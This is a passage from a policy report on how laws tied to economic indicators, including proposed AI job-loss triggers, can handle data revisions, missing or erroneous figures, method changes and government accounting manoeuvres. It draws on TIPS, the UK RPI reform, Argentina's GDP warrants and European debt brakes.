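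Waiting also does not show when employment fell. The bureau compares the survey with the full count only for March, and it spreads the error over the preceding months on the assumption that it built up at a steady rate. For the 2025 benchmark, that meant lowering each successive month by about 72,000 more than the one before. If a rule uses the month in which employment first fell below a threshold, the month identified from the revised series depends partly on this assumption.

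Job counts for smaller groups of workers have larger percentage revisions. Revisions changed the average state's job count for September 2025 by 0.9%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) revised total employment for March 2026 by only 0.1%, but it raised the count for the information industry, which includes software publishing, by 3%, or 87,000 jobs. From 2014 to 2024, benchmark revisions changed that industry's count by an average of about 1.8%, up or down. A trigger designed to detect AI job losses from a 2% fall in the industry would therefore rely on a change about the size of an ordinary revision.

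Waiting therefore suits decisions that are slow anyway, such as setting the rate of a permanent tax, but is a poor choice for emergency help.

### Acting now and correcting later

A true-up seems to combine the speed of the first published figure with the accuracy of the final one. Its success depends mostly on whether the payment can be corrected without asking people to give money back.

After an error in a published price index, payments tied to the index often return to the correct level at the next adjustment. Suppose the right values for three years are 100, 103 and 106, but the second year's value is published as 104. A $1,000 monthly pension rises by 4% instead of 3%, to $1,040. The next adjustment compares 106 with 104, so the pension rises by 1.9% instead of 2.9%, to about $1,060, the same as if the error had never happened. The pensioner keeps the extra $10 a month paid in the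 second year.

A benefit that starts by mistake cannot be offset with a smaller increase the following year. The Department of Labor's older regulation for Extended Benefits lets a state correct a decision to switch the program on or off only within three weeks. Money paid in error is hard to recover, as noted earlier, and wrongly withheld benefits are just as hard to restore. People must actively look for work to qualify, and those told that the program is off have no reason to meet its requirements. An official reviewing their claims months later would find many of them ineligible for weeks in which they should have been paid.

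One solution is a one-sided true-up, in which the government pays arrears if an error left claimants underpaid but never recovers overpayments. The law would have to waive the job-search requirement for the weeks the arrears cover, or accept other evidence. This protects people with little money, but the legislature should budget for the cost. Arrears paid a year late would still come too late for someone who could not pay the rent at the time.

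True-ups work better between institutions. If the federal government sends money to states according to a labor-market indicator, and the indicator is later revised, it can adjust the next year's grant by the difference. Some debt rules keep a running account of such differences. A levy on AI companies could work the same way.

### Demanding a margin

The fourth option is to act on the first published figure, but only if it clears the threshold by some margin. The margin needed depends on the kind of revisions and how large they usually are.

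Economists classify data revisions as news or noise. A revision is news if the first figure was the best possible forecast from the available data and the change reflects information that nobody had at the time. It is noise if later data removed a measurement error from the first figure, such as one caused by an unrepresentative sample. Unlike news, noise can be partly predicted from the first figure, because an unusually high figure is more likely than others to contain an upward error.

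For news, the calculation is simple. Let *T* be the threshold, *x* the first print and σ the standard deviation of past revisions, which is a measure of their typical size. If revisions average zero and follow a bell curve, then

chance that the final value is below the threshold = Φ((*T* − *x*)/σ),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With a threshold of 6.5% and revisions of 0.2 points, a first print of 6.6% gives Φ(−0.5), or about 31%.

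| First print | Chance that the final value is below 6.5% |
|---|---|
| 6.5% | 50% |
| 6.6% | 31% |
| 6.7% | 16% |
| 6.8% | 7% |
| 6.9% | 2% |

To reduce the chance to 10%, the rule must require a reading of about 6.76%, or 6.8% if the rate is published to one decimal place.

This connects to the earlier formula for weighing the cost of a false alarm, *F*, against that of a miss, *M*. If the problem counts as real whenever the final value reaches the threshold, the rule should fire once

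*x* > *T* + σΦ⁻¹(*F*/(*F* + *M*)),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. If a false alarm is nine times as costly as a miss, the rule should fire at about 6.76%. If a miss is four times as costly, it should fire at about 6.33%, before the reading has even reached the threshold. A margin can therefore go in either direction, and drafters who add one automatically "to be safe" are assuming that false alarms are the worse mistake.

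*News or Noise?* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) is the classic study of the two kinds of revision. It compared successive US estimates of gross national product (GNP), a measure of the economy's total output, for each quarter from late 1975 to 1982. Revisions to inflation-adjusted growth were large. The gap between the estimate published 15 days after the quarter and the final one had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, at an annual rate. By the same calculation as for unemployment above, if the early estimate showed no growth, there was an 18% chance that the final figure would be above 2%.

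To tell news from noise, they checked what the revisions were correlated with. Revisions that remove noise should be correlated with the first estimate, because it contains the error, while revisions that add news should be correlated only with the later one. Early estimates should also vary more than final ones if the revisions remove noise, and less if they add news. On both tests the GNP revisions looked like news. Interest rates and stock returns did not predict the revisions, although the authors warned that their sample was small.

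That result does not cover other indicators, so a drafter should run the same test on the one the rule will use. The test requires the first published values and later values for the same periods. If high first values tend to be followed by downward revisions, at least part of the revision is noise.

Noise requires a further adjustment because the formula above takes the first print as the best guess of the final value. Suppose that a state's earlier figures and other evidence pointed to an unemployment rate of 6.0%, give or take 0.3 points, and that the first print of 6.6% contains a measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The best guess then lies between the two numbers, weighted by their reliability:

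6.0 + (6.6 − 6.0) × 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 6.42%.

The remaining uncertainty is about 0.17 points, so the chance that the true rate is below 6.5% is about 69%, compared with 31% under the news assumption. To bring that chance down to 10%, the first print would have to be about 7.03%, compared with 6.76% under the news assumption. If the other evidence had instead pointed to 7%, the adjustment would make a reading of 6.6% a more reliable sign that the rate had passed the threshold.

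None of these calculations covers gross errors or changes of method. Michigan's correction in 2021 moved its rate by 1.7 points, more than eight times the typical revision assumed here. If revisions followed a bell curve, one that large would be practically impossible. Mankiw and Shapiro deliberately removed changes of definition from their data, so a margin calculated their way protects only against revisions.

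### Choosing by what can be undone

A payment that can be stopped later should normally start based on the first published figure. Delay does more harm than a mistaken payment, because later support can't help a household through the months it has already gone without.

A restriction with permanent effects should require the figure to pass the threshold by a margin or be confirmed. If a rule makes a company abandon a training run or close a business line, the company can't recover what it lost when the figure is corrected a year later. Confirmation is most useful when it comes from a different source, such as tax records for the payroll survey. A second month of the same survey helps less because it can repeat the same error.

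The choice is difficult when waiting could also do permanent harm, for example by allowing the release of a dangerous AI system. A drafter can then split the response into two steps. The first published figure would start a hold that expires on a fixed date, and only a confirmed figure could extend the restriction beyond that date. An unnecessary hold would be expensive, but temporary.

Anthropic's 10% tier would expand unemployment insurance, and the company says it would also support rules on how fast firms displace workers. The insurance could expand as soon as the first published unemployment rate reaches 10%. The rules would be harder to reverse once companies had reorganized around them, so they should require a higher reading. If revisions to the national rate are news (not predictable from the first release) with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, a reading of 10.2% would leave about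 a 2% chance that the final figure is below 10%.

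## Planning for new methods, errors and missing data

Choosing between the first print and a later vintage assumes that the agency has published a number, calculated it correctly and used the same method as before. All three assumptions are likely to fail at some point during the life of a law. A fallback rule sets out in advance what happens when a number is missing, wrong or discontinued.

### When the number is missing

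The US Treasury needs a detailed fallback rule because it sells bonds that follow consumer prices for up to 30 years. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pt. 356, App. B* (2014) sets out what happens to these Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) if the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises the price index, changes it fundamentally, discontinues it or fails to publish it. If the index for month *M* has not appeared by the end of the following month, the Treasury calculates a substitute:

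CPI(*M*) = CPI(*M*−1) × [CPI(*M*−1) / CPI(*M*−13)]^(1/12).

The formula assumes that prices rose at the average monthly pace of the last 12 months for which data exist. If *N* months have passed since the last published index, the Treasury starts from that index and uses the exponent *N*/12.

The Treasury first needed the formula in 2025. A government shutdown lasted from October 1 to November 12, and the bureau could not collect October's survey prices. The index had been 315.301 in September 2024 and 324.800 in September 2025, so the substitute for October was

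324.800 × (324.800 / 315.301)^(1/12) = 325.604.

That is a monthly rise of 0.248%, according to TipsWatch's *Synthetic calculation results in 0.25% inflation for October* (2025). The Treasury announced the number on November 26 and said it would keep using it even if the bureau later published a real one, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* (2025). The $2.1 trillion market for these bonds had not needed a substitute since the first sale in 1997, according to Kitco's *US government shutdown may prompt first-ever workaround for inflation-protected bonds* (2025). The formula was already in the regulation, so nobody had to negotiate over it.

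The substitute affected most holders only briefly. A bond's value on the first day of a month depends on the index from three months earlier, and the Treasury interpolates for the days between. October's number therefore affected values only from December 2 to January 31. However, one 20-year bond matured on January 15, 2026, and October's number had a weight of 17/31 in its final payment. If the substitute was 0.2% too high, the Treasury overpaid by about $1.10 for every $1,000 of adjusted principal, and later data will not correct the error.

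Private contracts based on the same index also needed a substitute value for October. ISDA, the derivatives trade association, recommended that firms copy the Treasury's method so that contracts would all use the same value, according to a notice carried by Mondo Visione.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics needed some value for October to calculate November's index, so it followed its existing procedure and carried forward the last price it had collected. Its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that the bureau rejected a trend formula partly because "last minute, unvetted judgment" could have looked like manipulation. The bureau surveys each group of rented homes every six months, so for October it reused April's rents and recorded no increase. The indexes it published before surveying the same homes again in April 2026 were therefore probably a little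 low. The Treasury's fallback rule did not correct them because they were not missing.

When data are missing, a trigger needs a different fallback from a bond. A bond must have a value every day, so a forecast is better than nothing, but a forecast can push a trigger over its threshold without any new evidence. For example, if a state's unemployment rate rose from 6.1% to 6.3% and the next month's figure is missing, extending the trend gives 6.5%, which would activate a trigger set at 6.5%.

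Even simple methods can disagree. The 2025 shutdown also left October without a national unemployment rate. Suppose a trigger uses a three-month average with a threshold of 6.5%, and the rate is 6.3% in September, missing in October and 6.7% in November. The average of the two known months is 6.5%, so the policy starts. If the agency carries September's rate forward, the average is 6.4% and it doesn't. The law should choose one method beforehand, for example:

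> If the agency has not published a month's rate by the end of the following month, the Secretary shall average the other months in the window. If two or more months are missing, the policy stays as it is for up to three months, after which the Secretary shall use the second indicator named in this Act. A rate published later does not change the result.

The three-month limit is there because a government that dislikes the policy could otherwise prevent it from starting by not publishing the number.

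### When the published number is wrong

An error, unlike an ordinary revision, means the agency departed from its own method. The US price index had a small error in 1999 and 2000, and the government treated bondholders and pensioners differently.

When a rented home gains central air conditioning, part of any rent increase pays for the better home, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics subtracts the equipment's value before comparing rents. When a home loses central air conditioning, the bureau should add that value back. Software introduced in January 1999 subtracted it in both cases, which made inflation look slightly too low. An analyst noticed the error in June 2000 while looking at one home's history, according to the bureau's *Revisions in January to August 2000 CPI Data*. That September the bureau raised the main index for each month of 2000 by 0.1 or 0.2 points. It had last revised the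 national all-items index in 1974.

On the day of the correction, the Bureau of Public Debt's *Statement on CPI Revision and Inflation-Indexed Securities* (2000) confirmed that payments on the Treasury's inflation-indexed bonds would continue to use the figures as first reported. An economist's note hosted by Ohio State University put the shortfall in the April and July interest payments at only about $20 per $1 million of bonds. The bonds' values caught up in November, when they started from the uncorrected August index and ended at the correct September one, so holders received a little extra that month.

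Social Security benefits could not catch up as quickly, because each year's increase builds on the last. The adjustment for December 1999 used the price indexes for July to September, and only September's was wrong, at 164.7 instead of 164.8. OMB's *Adjustments for Consumer Price Index Computation Error for 1999* (2001), a bulletin from the White House budget office, lists both series. The error lowered the three-month average by only about 0.02%, but after rounding, benefits rose by 2.4% instead of 2.5%.

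Congress passed a law requiring agencies to make up the shortfall. In July 2001 about 50 million people received one-time payments, most of no more than $19, or $1 for each month since January 2000 (Social Security Administration, 2001). Monthly benefits then rose to the correct level. Legally, the earlier payments still count as correct, and the agency's 2004 staff instructions leave them in the records as paid. This is the one-sided true-up described earlier, and it avoided reopening some 50 million payment histories.

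The different treatment was reasonable. Bondholders had bought a contract that specified what would happen, and many had since sold their bonds, so finding out who had lost money would have cost more than the loss. The Social Security Administration knew whom it had underpaid, and even a small error would have carried over into every later benefit.

A clause that simply says "use the corrected figure" would not have helped these pensioners. The bureau never republished the 1999 indexes, because the error in the overall index was never more than 0.1 points that year and its policy discourages corrections that reach far back. The correct numbers appeared in an attachment to the budget office's bulletin. A better clause would cover an error that the agency admits but does not correct in its tables:

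> If the agency acknowledges within two years that a figure departed from its published method, the Secretary shall recalculate the result, even if the agency does not republish the figure. Anyone underpaid receives the difference, and anyone overpaid keeps the excess. If the recalculated figure would have started the policy, and the latest figure still meets the exit test, the policy starts at once.

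The exit test prevents a correction from starting emergency aid after the emergency has ended.

### When the method changes

The UK's Retail Prices Index (RPI) shows what can happen when a flawed method becomes too valuable to fix. One flaw is that it uses the Carli formula, which takes the ordinary average of price ratios, for part of its basket. Suppose a shirt goes from £10 to £20 in one shop and from £20 to £10 in another. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average is 1.25, so the formula shows a 25% rise even though the two prices have only changed places. The Jevons formula multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root, which gives 1, or no change.

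The Carli formula is sensitive to how widely price changes vary. In 2010 the statistics office changed how it collected clothing prices, and the new data varied more. This raised RPI inflation by 0.3 percentage points, according to Wired-Gov's *Retail Price Index must be fixed, says Lords Committee* (2019). The UK Statistics Authority admitted the error but did not correct it. Simon Briscoe, a witness before the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, called the RPI "fundamentally fine" and blamed the clothing change for the problem.

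By 2022, the Authority and its opponents in court agreed that RPI rose about one percentage point a year faster than CPIH, the UK's main measure of consumer prices including housing costs. If CPIH rises by 2% a year and RPI by 3%, after 20 years a payment that follows RPI will be about 22% larger than one that follows CPIH.

An old bond clause was one reason the flaws lasted. The government has linked bonds to RPI since 1981. Those it issued up to 2002 let holders demand early repayment if a "fundamental change" to the index harmed them. To protect the Treasury from such demands, a 2007 law gave the Chancellor, the UK finance minister, a veto over such changes. The last bonds with this clause mature in 2030.

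Few holders would have used the clause. HM Treasury and UK Statistics Authority's *A Response to the Consultation on the Reform to Retail Prices Index* (2020) reports that the likely repayment price for the last bond was far below its market value. The Chancellor still withheld consent until the bond matured, so the clause helped to delay the reform for everyone. From February 2030, RPI will use the methods and data of CPIH.

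Bonds issued since 2005 have a different clause, which requires the Chancellor to choose a replacement that is fair to both the Treasury and bondholders if RPI ceases to be published. The pension funds of BT, Ford and Marks & Spencer argued in court that RPI would effectively cease to exist in 2030. They said the reform had already cut the value of the affected bonds by £90–100 billion.

The funds lost on every point. The High Court held in *BT Pension Scheme Trustees -v- UK Statistics Authority* (2022) that the replacement clause does not apply, because an index called RPI will still come out every month. It also held that the Authority's job is to produce good statistics, and that Parliament had not authorized it to weigh bondholders' losses against others' gains. The judge refused permission to appeal and the funds did not pursue the case further, according to BT Pension Scheme's *RPI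 Judicial Review update* (2022).

City A.M.'s *The Lords have spoken* estimated that the flawed index gave bondholders a windfall of perhaps £1 billion a year. The reform will reverse many of the resulting gains and losses.

| Group | While RPI runs high | From 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of RPI-linked government bonds | Receive more | Receive less |
| Taxpayers | Pay more debt interest | Pay less debt interest |
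| Student-loan borrowers and rail passengers | Pay more | Pay less, where charges still follow RPI |
| People with RPI-linked pensions | Get larger yearly increases | Lose an estimated 4–9% of lifetime benefits |
| Pension funds with RPI-linked bonds that owe pensions linked to another index, the CPI | Gain | Their assets lose value but their debts do not |
| Pension funds whose RPI-linked assets match their debts | Little effect | Little effect |

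Bondholders had asked for an index of "CPIH+X," where X would preserve the usual gap between the two measures. They pointed to the replacement of LIBOR, an interest rate used in many financial contracts. In that case, the parties added a fixed margin to the new rate, based on the five-year median difference between the two rates. The Authority replied that adding X had no statistical basis, and it was right, since an inflation index should measure inflation. But a contract can add X without changing the statistic, and the bond contracts had no such provision.

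A replacement clause should apply when an index changes in substance, even if its name survives. *Chancellor responds to RPI consultation* reports the Royal Statistical Society's objection that RPI is meant to reflect the cost of living, while CPIH is meant to track the economy as a whole. In the society's view, the reform therefore changes what RPI measures. The American bond rule covers this case by requiring the Treasury to replace the index after a fundamental change that materially harms investors. However, the Treasury Secretary decides whether a change meets that test, even though the Treasury owes the money.

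Second, narrow series are more likely to disappear. In 2030 the statistics office will stop publishing RPI's components and variants, including one that excludes mortgage interest. Only 39 of 831 responses to the consultation gave any information about who used these series. A rule that depends on employment in a single AI-exposed occupation runs the same risk.

### When a new base year moves growth past a threshold

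"Rebasing" can mean two things. For a price index, it often means only a change of scale, such as setting 2025 to 100 instead of 1983. This changes every value in the same proportion, so growth rates stay the same apart from rounding. The TIPS rule keeps using the old scale for as long as the bureau publishes it.

A new base year can change the measured growth rate of gross domestic product (GDP), because statisticians value each year's output at base-year prices. If phone services were expensive in the old base year and cheap in the new one, fast growth in phone services will add less to GDP growth after the switch.

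Argentina's GDP-linked securities show that large payments can depend on how a statistic is calculated. The country gave the securities to creditors who accepted new bonds in its 2005 and 2010 debt restructurings. They paid out for a year only if real GDP was above a level set in the contract, growth was above a scheduled rate and total payments were still below a cap. For 2013, the scheduled growth rate was about 3.22%. In early 2014 the statistics agency, already notorious for falsified inflation figures, switched from measuring GDP in 1993 prices to 2004 prices and reported 2013 growth of 3.0%. Because 3.0% was below the scheduled rate, Argentina paid nothing for that year, although an official monthly index at 1993 prices had pointed to growth of about 4.9%.

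The contract did provide for a new base year. It said to convert the scheduled GDP for each year by the ratio of actual GDP in new prices to actual GDP in old prices. Call that ratio *r*. The required growth for 2013 then becomes

1.0322 × (*r*₂₀₁₃ / *r*₂₀₁₂) − 1.

If both years use the same ratio, it cancels out and the requirement stays at 3.22%. If each year uses its own ratio, *r*₂₀₁₃ / *r*₂₀₁₂ equals growth in new prices divided by growth in old prices. With the rounded figures above, that is 1.030/1.049, which lowers the requirement to about 1.35%. Growth of 3.0% therefore fails if both years use the same ratio but passes easily if each uses its own.

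Converting each year separately always gives the same result as the original test in the original prices. Growth of 3.0% exceeds 1.35% because, in the original prices, 4.9% exceeds 3.22%. The method therefore protects investors from the change of base year, but it requires GDP figures in old prices for both years.

Investors sued in London and New York. In Palladian Partners v Argentina (2023), the English High Court accepted the investors' reading and ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion on the euro securities. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in 2024. A federal judge in New York dismissed similar claims in 2024 because the investors had not met the contract's conditions for suing. The different outcomes therefore do not mean the courts disagreed about how to convert the growth rate.

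A public program can reasonably choose either method, as long as the law says which. If it wants the best current measure of growth, the clause can be short:

> The required growth rate remains 3.22% if the agency changes the base year. The agency's figures for both years must use the same base.

If people have already paid for a right that depends on the old measure, the contract should keep the original test and require the agency to continue the old series. In both cases, the text should include a worked numerical example. The TIPS regulation does this for its ordinary calculations, and an example in Argentina's contract could have settled what the conversion meant.

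### Four ways to handle a new method

Each of these cases used one of four approaches, or a mixture of them.

| Approach | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the old method | The rule keeps its original meaning | Known flaws persist, and someone must pay to keep the old series going |
| Follow the official series | Simple, and uses the best available data | The policy can start or stop because of a technical change |
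| Run both series and link them | Separates the change of method from real changes | Needs an overlap, and can preserve an old error |
| Let an independent expert convert the threshold | Can deal with changes that no formula anticipates | Slower, and easier to dispute |

Following the official series is usually fine for indexing but riskier for a trigger. Freezing the method suits a contract with an end date, but it can go wrong in a law that lasts for decades, as it did with RPI. For most triggers, the best default is to link the series and bring in an expert if the link fails.

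### Linking the old and new series

Suppose a program starts when employment in an industry falls below 950,000. The agency adopts a new method that gives results 3% lower, and it publishes both series for a year.

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Average employment during the overlap | 1,000,000 | 970,000 |
| Fall needed to reach 950,000 | 5% | 2.1% |
| Threshold after rescaling | 950,000 | 921,500 |
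| Fall needed to reach the rescaled threshold | 5% | 5% |

The calculation is

new threshold = old threshold × (new average / old average) = 950,000 × 0.97 = 921,500.

Without the adjustment, a modest decline to 945,000 under the new method would start the program, even though the old method would have shown about 974,000. The law should fix the length of the overlap in advance so that nobody can pick the months that give a convenient ratio. If the indicator is itself a percentage, such as the unemployment rate or the labor share, the law should also state that the adjustment is relative. A threshold of 6.5% becomes 6.3% after a 3% reduction, but 3.5% after a reduction of three percentage points.

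A new method can also distort triggers that compare a current figure with an earlier one. Suppose a state's unemployment rate is 12% higher than a year ago, so it passes the 110% test in Extended Benefits. If the new method lowers the current rate by 3% and the agency leaves last year's rate unchanged, the ratio falls from 112% to 108.6% and the state fails the test. The agency can prevent this by rescaling the earlier rate too.

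The UK statisticians will link the old and new series instead of the threshold. They will take the last RPI value calculated by the old method and apply the new method's monthly growth to it. In their worked example, which imagines a switch in February 2017, the January index of 265.5 rises by 0.6% to 267.1. The index does not jump, but for the first year its annual growth rate compares a new-method month with an old-method one. Annual growth in February 2017 is 2.7% for RPI and 2.3% for CPIH, so a trigger set at 2.5% annual inflation would have fired on the linked index that month but not on CPIH. The two rates agree only a year later, at 2.4%.

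A single ratio works only if it is stable. If the monthly ratios during the overlap stay near 0.97, the methods differ in level and rescaling solves the problem. If they drift from 0.99 to 0.95, the average is still 0.97, but the methods give different growth rates and the threshold will soon be wrong again. RPI and CPIH have this problem because the gap between their levels widens by about 1% every year. A rule that fires at 4% RPI inflation would need a threshold of about 3% CPIH inflation to keep its old meaning.

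### When rescaling preserves a mistake

Suppose a city restricts water use when its reservoir holds less than 100 days' supply, because repairing the main pipeline could take that long. A new survey shows that the reservoir has always held 3% less than the gauge indicated. The city should keep the threshold at 100 days. Rescaling it to 97 would keep the restrictions as frequent as before, but the city could run out of water three days before the repair was finished.

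The right choice depends on where the threshold came from. In the reservoir example, it came from a real need, and a better measurement shows how close the city is to falling short. In the employment example, the drafters may have picked 950,000 because it was 5% below the figure the old method gave in a normal year. In that case, the threshold includes the old method's error, so the threshold and the method should change together.

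The dispute over RPI was difficult because both arguments applied to the same index. Investors could say that the price they paid for their bonds reflected its upward bias, so removing the bias took away something they had bought. Students had made no such bargain, and an adjustment that preserved the gap would have kept overcharging them. No single correction could be fair to both groups, which is another reason to put any compensation in the individual contract or program.

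A drafter should therefore record in the law why the threshold has its value. Years later, that record will tell an official or expert whether to rescale it. A clause for method changes could read:

> When the agency adopts a new method, it shall publish both the old and new series for at least 12 months, during which the trigger shall use the old series. The Secretary shall then multiply the threshold by the ratio of the new series' average to the old series' average over the first 12 months. If the monthly ratios vary by more than 0.01, or if the new method corrects an error that did not affect the choice of threshold, an independent expert shall instead decide whether and how to change the threshold, according to the purpose stated in this Act.

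## Stopping governments from accounting their way around a threshold

When a trigger binds the government, officials may have a reason to change the number it depends on. Governments have done this under debt brakes, which limit public borrowing. The defenses some countries have built into these rules would also suit an AI law that requires a government to pay for something, such as support for displaced workers, once a number crosses a threshold.

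### The Swiss spending ceiling

Switzerland has had a federal debt brake since 2003. It limits spending, using a formula that the Federal Council's *The Swiss debt brake* (2013) explains in detail:

spending ceiling = expected revenue × (trend GDP / actual GDP).

Trend GDP is an estimate of what the economy would produce in a normal year. Suppose the government expects revenue of 80 billion francs, and a slump has left trend GDP 2% above actual GDP. The spending ceiling is 80 × 1.02 = 81.6 billion, so the government may run a deficit of 1.6 billion. If trend GDP were 2% below actual GDP, the ceiling would be 78.4 billion and the government would have to run a surplus. For 2027 the ratio of trend to actual GDP is 1.007, which permits a deficit of 653 million francs, according to the Federal Finance Administration's *Compliance with the debt brake* (2026).

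The formula copes well with errors in forecasting GDP. If revenue is a fixed share *t* of actual GDP, then

*t* × actual GDP × (trend GDP / actual GDP) = *t* × trend GDP.

If output is 1% lower than expected and revenue falls in proportion, the ratio of trend to actual GDP rises by about 1% and the ceiling stays where it was. Swiss revenue is close to proportional, since the Federal Council estimates that it changes by 1.06% in the short run for each 1% change in GDP. An error in trend GDP, however, does change the ceiling. If the estimate is 1% too high, the ceiling in the example is about 0.8 billion francs too high.

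Revenue can also miss its forecast for reasons unrelated to GDP, so officials recalculate the ceiling after the year ends, using actual revenue and newer GDP figures. They compare it with what the government spent and record the difference in a compensation account, a running tally that holds no money. If revenue in the example was only 78 billion, the ceiling should have been 78 × 1.02 = 79.56 billion. A government that spent the full 81.6 billion has overspent by 2.04 billion and must make up for it with lower ceilings in later years. If the accumulated overspending exceeds 6% of annual spending, about 4.9 billion here, the government must eliminate the excess within three years.

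The account works in only one direction, because surpluses do not raise later spending ceilings. The Federal Council had proposed that they should, but parliament decided that they should reduce debt instead. Surpluses then accumulated, partly because departments may not exceed their approved budgets and therefore budget cautiously. Ordinary spending did not exceed the budget in any year from 2003 to 2024, according to the Swiss government. In 2024 the rule allowed a deficit of 504 million francs, but the government ran a surplus of 817 million in its ordinary budget, the Federal Finance Administration reports. By then the compensation account had a credit of 20 billion francs. The rule was intended to stabilize debt but had reduced it, so a drafter should copy the one-sided version only if the aim is reduction.

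Emergency spending has a separate account. Parliament can exceed the ceiling for events beyond the government's control, but only by a majority of all members in both chambers and only for amounts of at least 0.5% of the ceiling. The government must normally make up the money within six years. Pandemic spending left a shortfall too large for that deadline. It was still 26.3 billion francs at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Department of Finance's *Federal debt*, and clearing it in six equal parts would take about 5% of federal spending each year. Parliament extended the deadline to 2035, with an option to go to 2039, but did not write off any of the shortfall.

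### Germany's €60 billion transfer

Germany based its debt brake largely on the Swiss one. In normal times the federal government may borrow up to 0.35% of GDP a year, or €14 billion in an economy of €4 trillion. The limit rises in a downturn and falls in a boom. Officials record borrowing above or below the limit in a control account. Once the accumulated excess passes 1% of GDP, the government must start to reduce it, but only while the economy is recovering and by no more than 0.35% of GDP a year.

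The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can suspend the limit in a natural catastrophe or an unusual emergency beyond the government's control. In April 2021 it used this escape clause to authorize another €60 billion of pandemic borrowing, which the government turned out not to need. In February 2022 parliament changed the 2021 budget retroactively and moved the unused authorization to a climate fund. The accounts assigned the borrowing to 2021, when the limit was suspended, so the government could borrow and spend the money in later years without counting it toward those years' limits.

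The constitutional court declared the transfer void in November 2023. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023) gives three reasons, each of them sufficient:

- Parliament had not shown how the climate fund's programs, most of which predated the crisis, would help to overcome the pandemic.
- Emergency borrowing must pay for measures in the same year as the emergency declaration.
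- Parliament could not amend the 2021 budget after 2021 had ended.

The second reason matters for any rule with annual limits. If one year is exempt, a government gains by booking other years' spending in it, so the rule should count money when the government borrows or spends it. The court also held that the longer a crisis lasts, the more detailed the government's reasons for further emergency borrowing must be. This standard would be useful for other escape clauses too, because a government has less excuse for a vague justification two years into an emergency than in the first week.

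In March 2025 Germany loosened the rule openly by amending its constitution. Defense and some other security spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts toward the limit. A new fund may borrow €500 billion over 12 years for infrastructure and climate projects. The states, which previously could not run structural deficits, may together borrow 0.35% of GDP a year.

The defense exemption has no cap. If Germany spends 3.5% of GDP on defense, the level that NATO members agreed in 2025 to reach by 2035, then 2.5% of GDP will be exempt, about seven times the ordinary limit. The government could also move projects it had already planned into the infrastructure fund and use the room in the ordinary budget for something else. To discourage this, the law requires investment to make up at least 10% of the ordinary budget, after some adjustments, but a government whose investment was above 10% can still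 move some of it.

A commission was supposed to propose a lasting reform of Germany's debt brake, but in July 2026 its members reportedly could not agree, and the finance minister was to receive three proposals, according to n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026). The governing parties were also divided, according to the Lausitzer Rundschau's *Schwarz-Rot* (2026).

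### Limits that depend on an estimate

The Swiss and German rules both depend on the output gap, the difference between actual GDP and what the economy would produce at normal capacity. Nobody can observe normal capacity, so economists estimate it by smoothing past GDP or by modeling the available workers, equipment and technology.

*The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2002) compares output-gap estimates made with the data available at the time with later estimates for the same periods. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself and lasted a long time. They came mainly from the difficulty of estimating the trend at the end of a series, when nobody yet knows whether a fall in output is temporary or permanent. Revisions to the GDP data mattered less. Methods that also used inflation data were no more accurate.

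Suppose officials drawing up a budget estimate that output is 2% below capacity, and revisions average zero with a standard deviation of two points. By the earlier formula for revisions, the chance that the economy was really at or above capacity, and that the government therefore should not have run a cyclical deficit, is Φ(−1), or about 16%.

Later research suggested that the US Federal Reserve's output gap estimates had become much more reliable since the mid-1990s. But *The Federal Reserve's output gap* finds that the improvement is much smaller after including the revisions that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and the revisions are still as large as the gap itself.

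The Swiss record looks better partly because of how the error is measured. From 1990 to 2012, the average error in the ratio of trend to actual GDP was only −0.03%, according to the Federal Council, which used simulations for the years before the rule existed. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, and the budgets missed both the recession of 2009 and the rebound of 2010. The comparison also stops when officials close the accounts for the year, so it leaves out later changes to the trend, which are the main problem that Orphanides and van Norden identified.

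The choice of method can matter as much as the data. A model of workers, capital and productivity shows the Swiss economy below capacity from 1991 to 1998. A statistical filter similar to the one in the debt brake shows the slump starting five quarters later and lasting about two years. The Federal Council concedes that a debt brake using this filter would have made the slump of the 1990s worse unless parliament had approved emergency spending. It still prefers the filter, because outside experts can repeat the calculation and because the permitted deficits and required surpluses cancel out over time. These are strong advantages for a rule that restrains the government, and a complex model gives officials more assumptions to adjust.

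The European Commission's estimates of potential output caused a wider dispute because they affected how much EU governments had to cut their deficits. In 2019 Robin Brooks, then chief economist of the Institute of International Finance, a banking association, began a "campaign against nonsense output gaps." The Commission estimated that Italy's economy was close to normal capacity, although about 10% of its workers were unemployed. Commission economists replied that the member states had agreed on the method and that its record compared well with those of other international organizations. But even the best available estimate can be too uncertain to decide whether a country has broken a rule. In 2024 the EU made government spending the main measure in its yearly checks, though estimates of potential output still help determine each country's spending path.

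A trigger based on "jobs lost to AI" would have the same weakness, since nobody can observe how many jobs there would have been without AI.

### Fixed debt limits in Poland and Slovakia

A threshold for total debt avoids using the output gap, but it depends on what the government counts as debt. Poland's constitution forbids borrowing that would take public debt above 60% of GDP, and an ordinary law sets lower thresholds as warnings. Above 55%, for example, the government must propose a budget that reduces the debt ratio, and it may not raise public-sector pay. In 2013, when debt was above the lowest threshold, then 50%, Poland suspended the restrictions that applied at that level.

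In February 2014 Poland took over about half the assets of the country's private pension funds. Most were government bonds, worth about 9% of GDP, which the state canceled, so measured debt fell at once. The state also became responsible for the pensions that those bonds would have helped to pay, but official debt does not include future pensions.

Supporters of the transfer had a reasonable argument. Poland had borrowed for years to replace the contributions workers paid into the private funds. Countries that pay pensions directly from current contributions have similar obligations but never record them as debt. Poland also lowered two thresholds in its new spending rule from 50% and 55% to 43% and 48%, so the transfer created less room for new borrowing than the fall in debt suggested.

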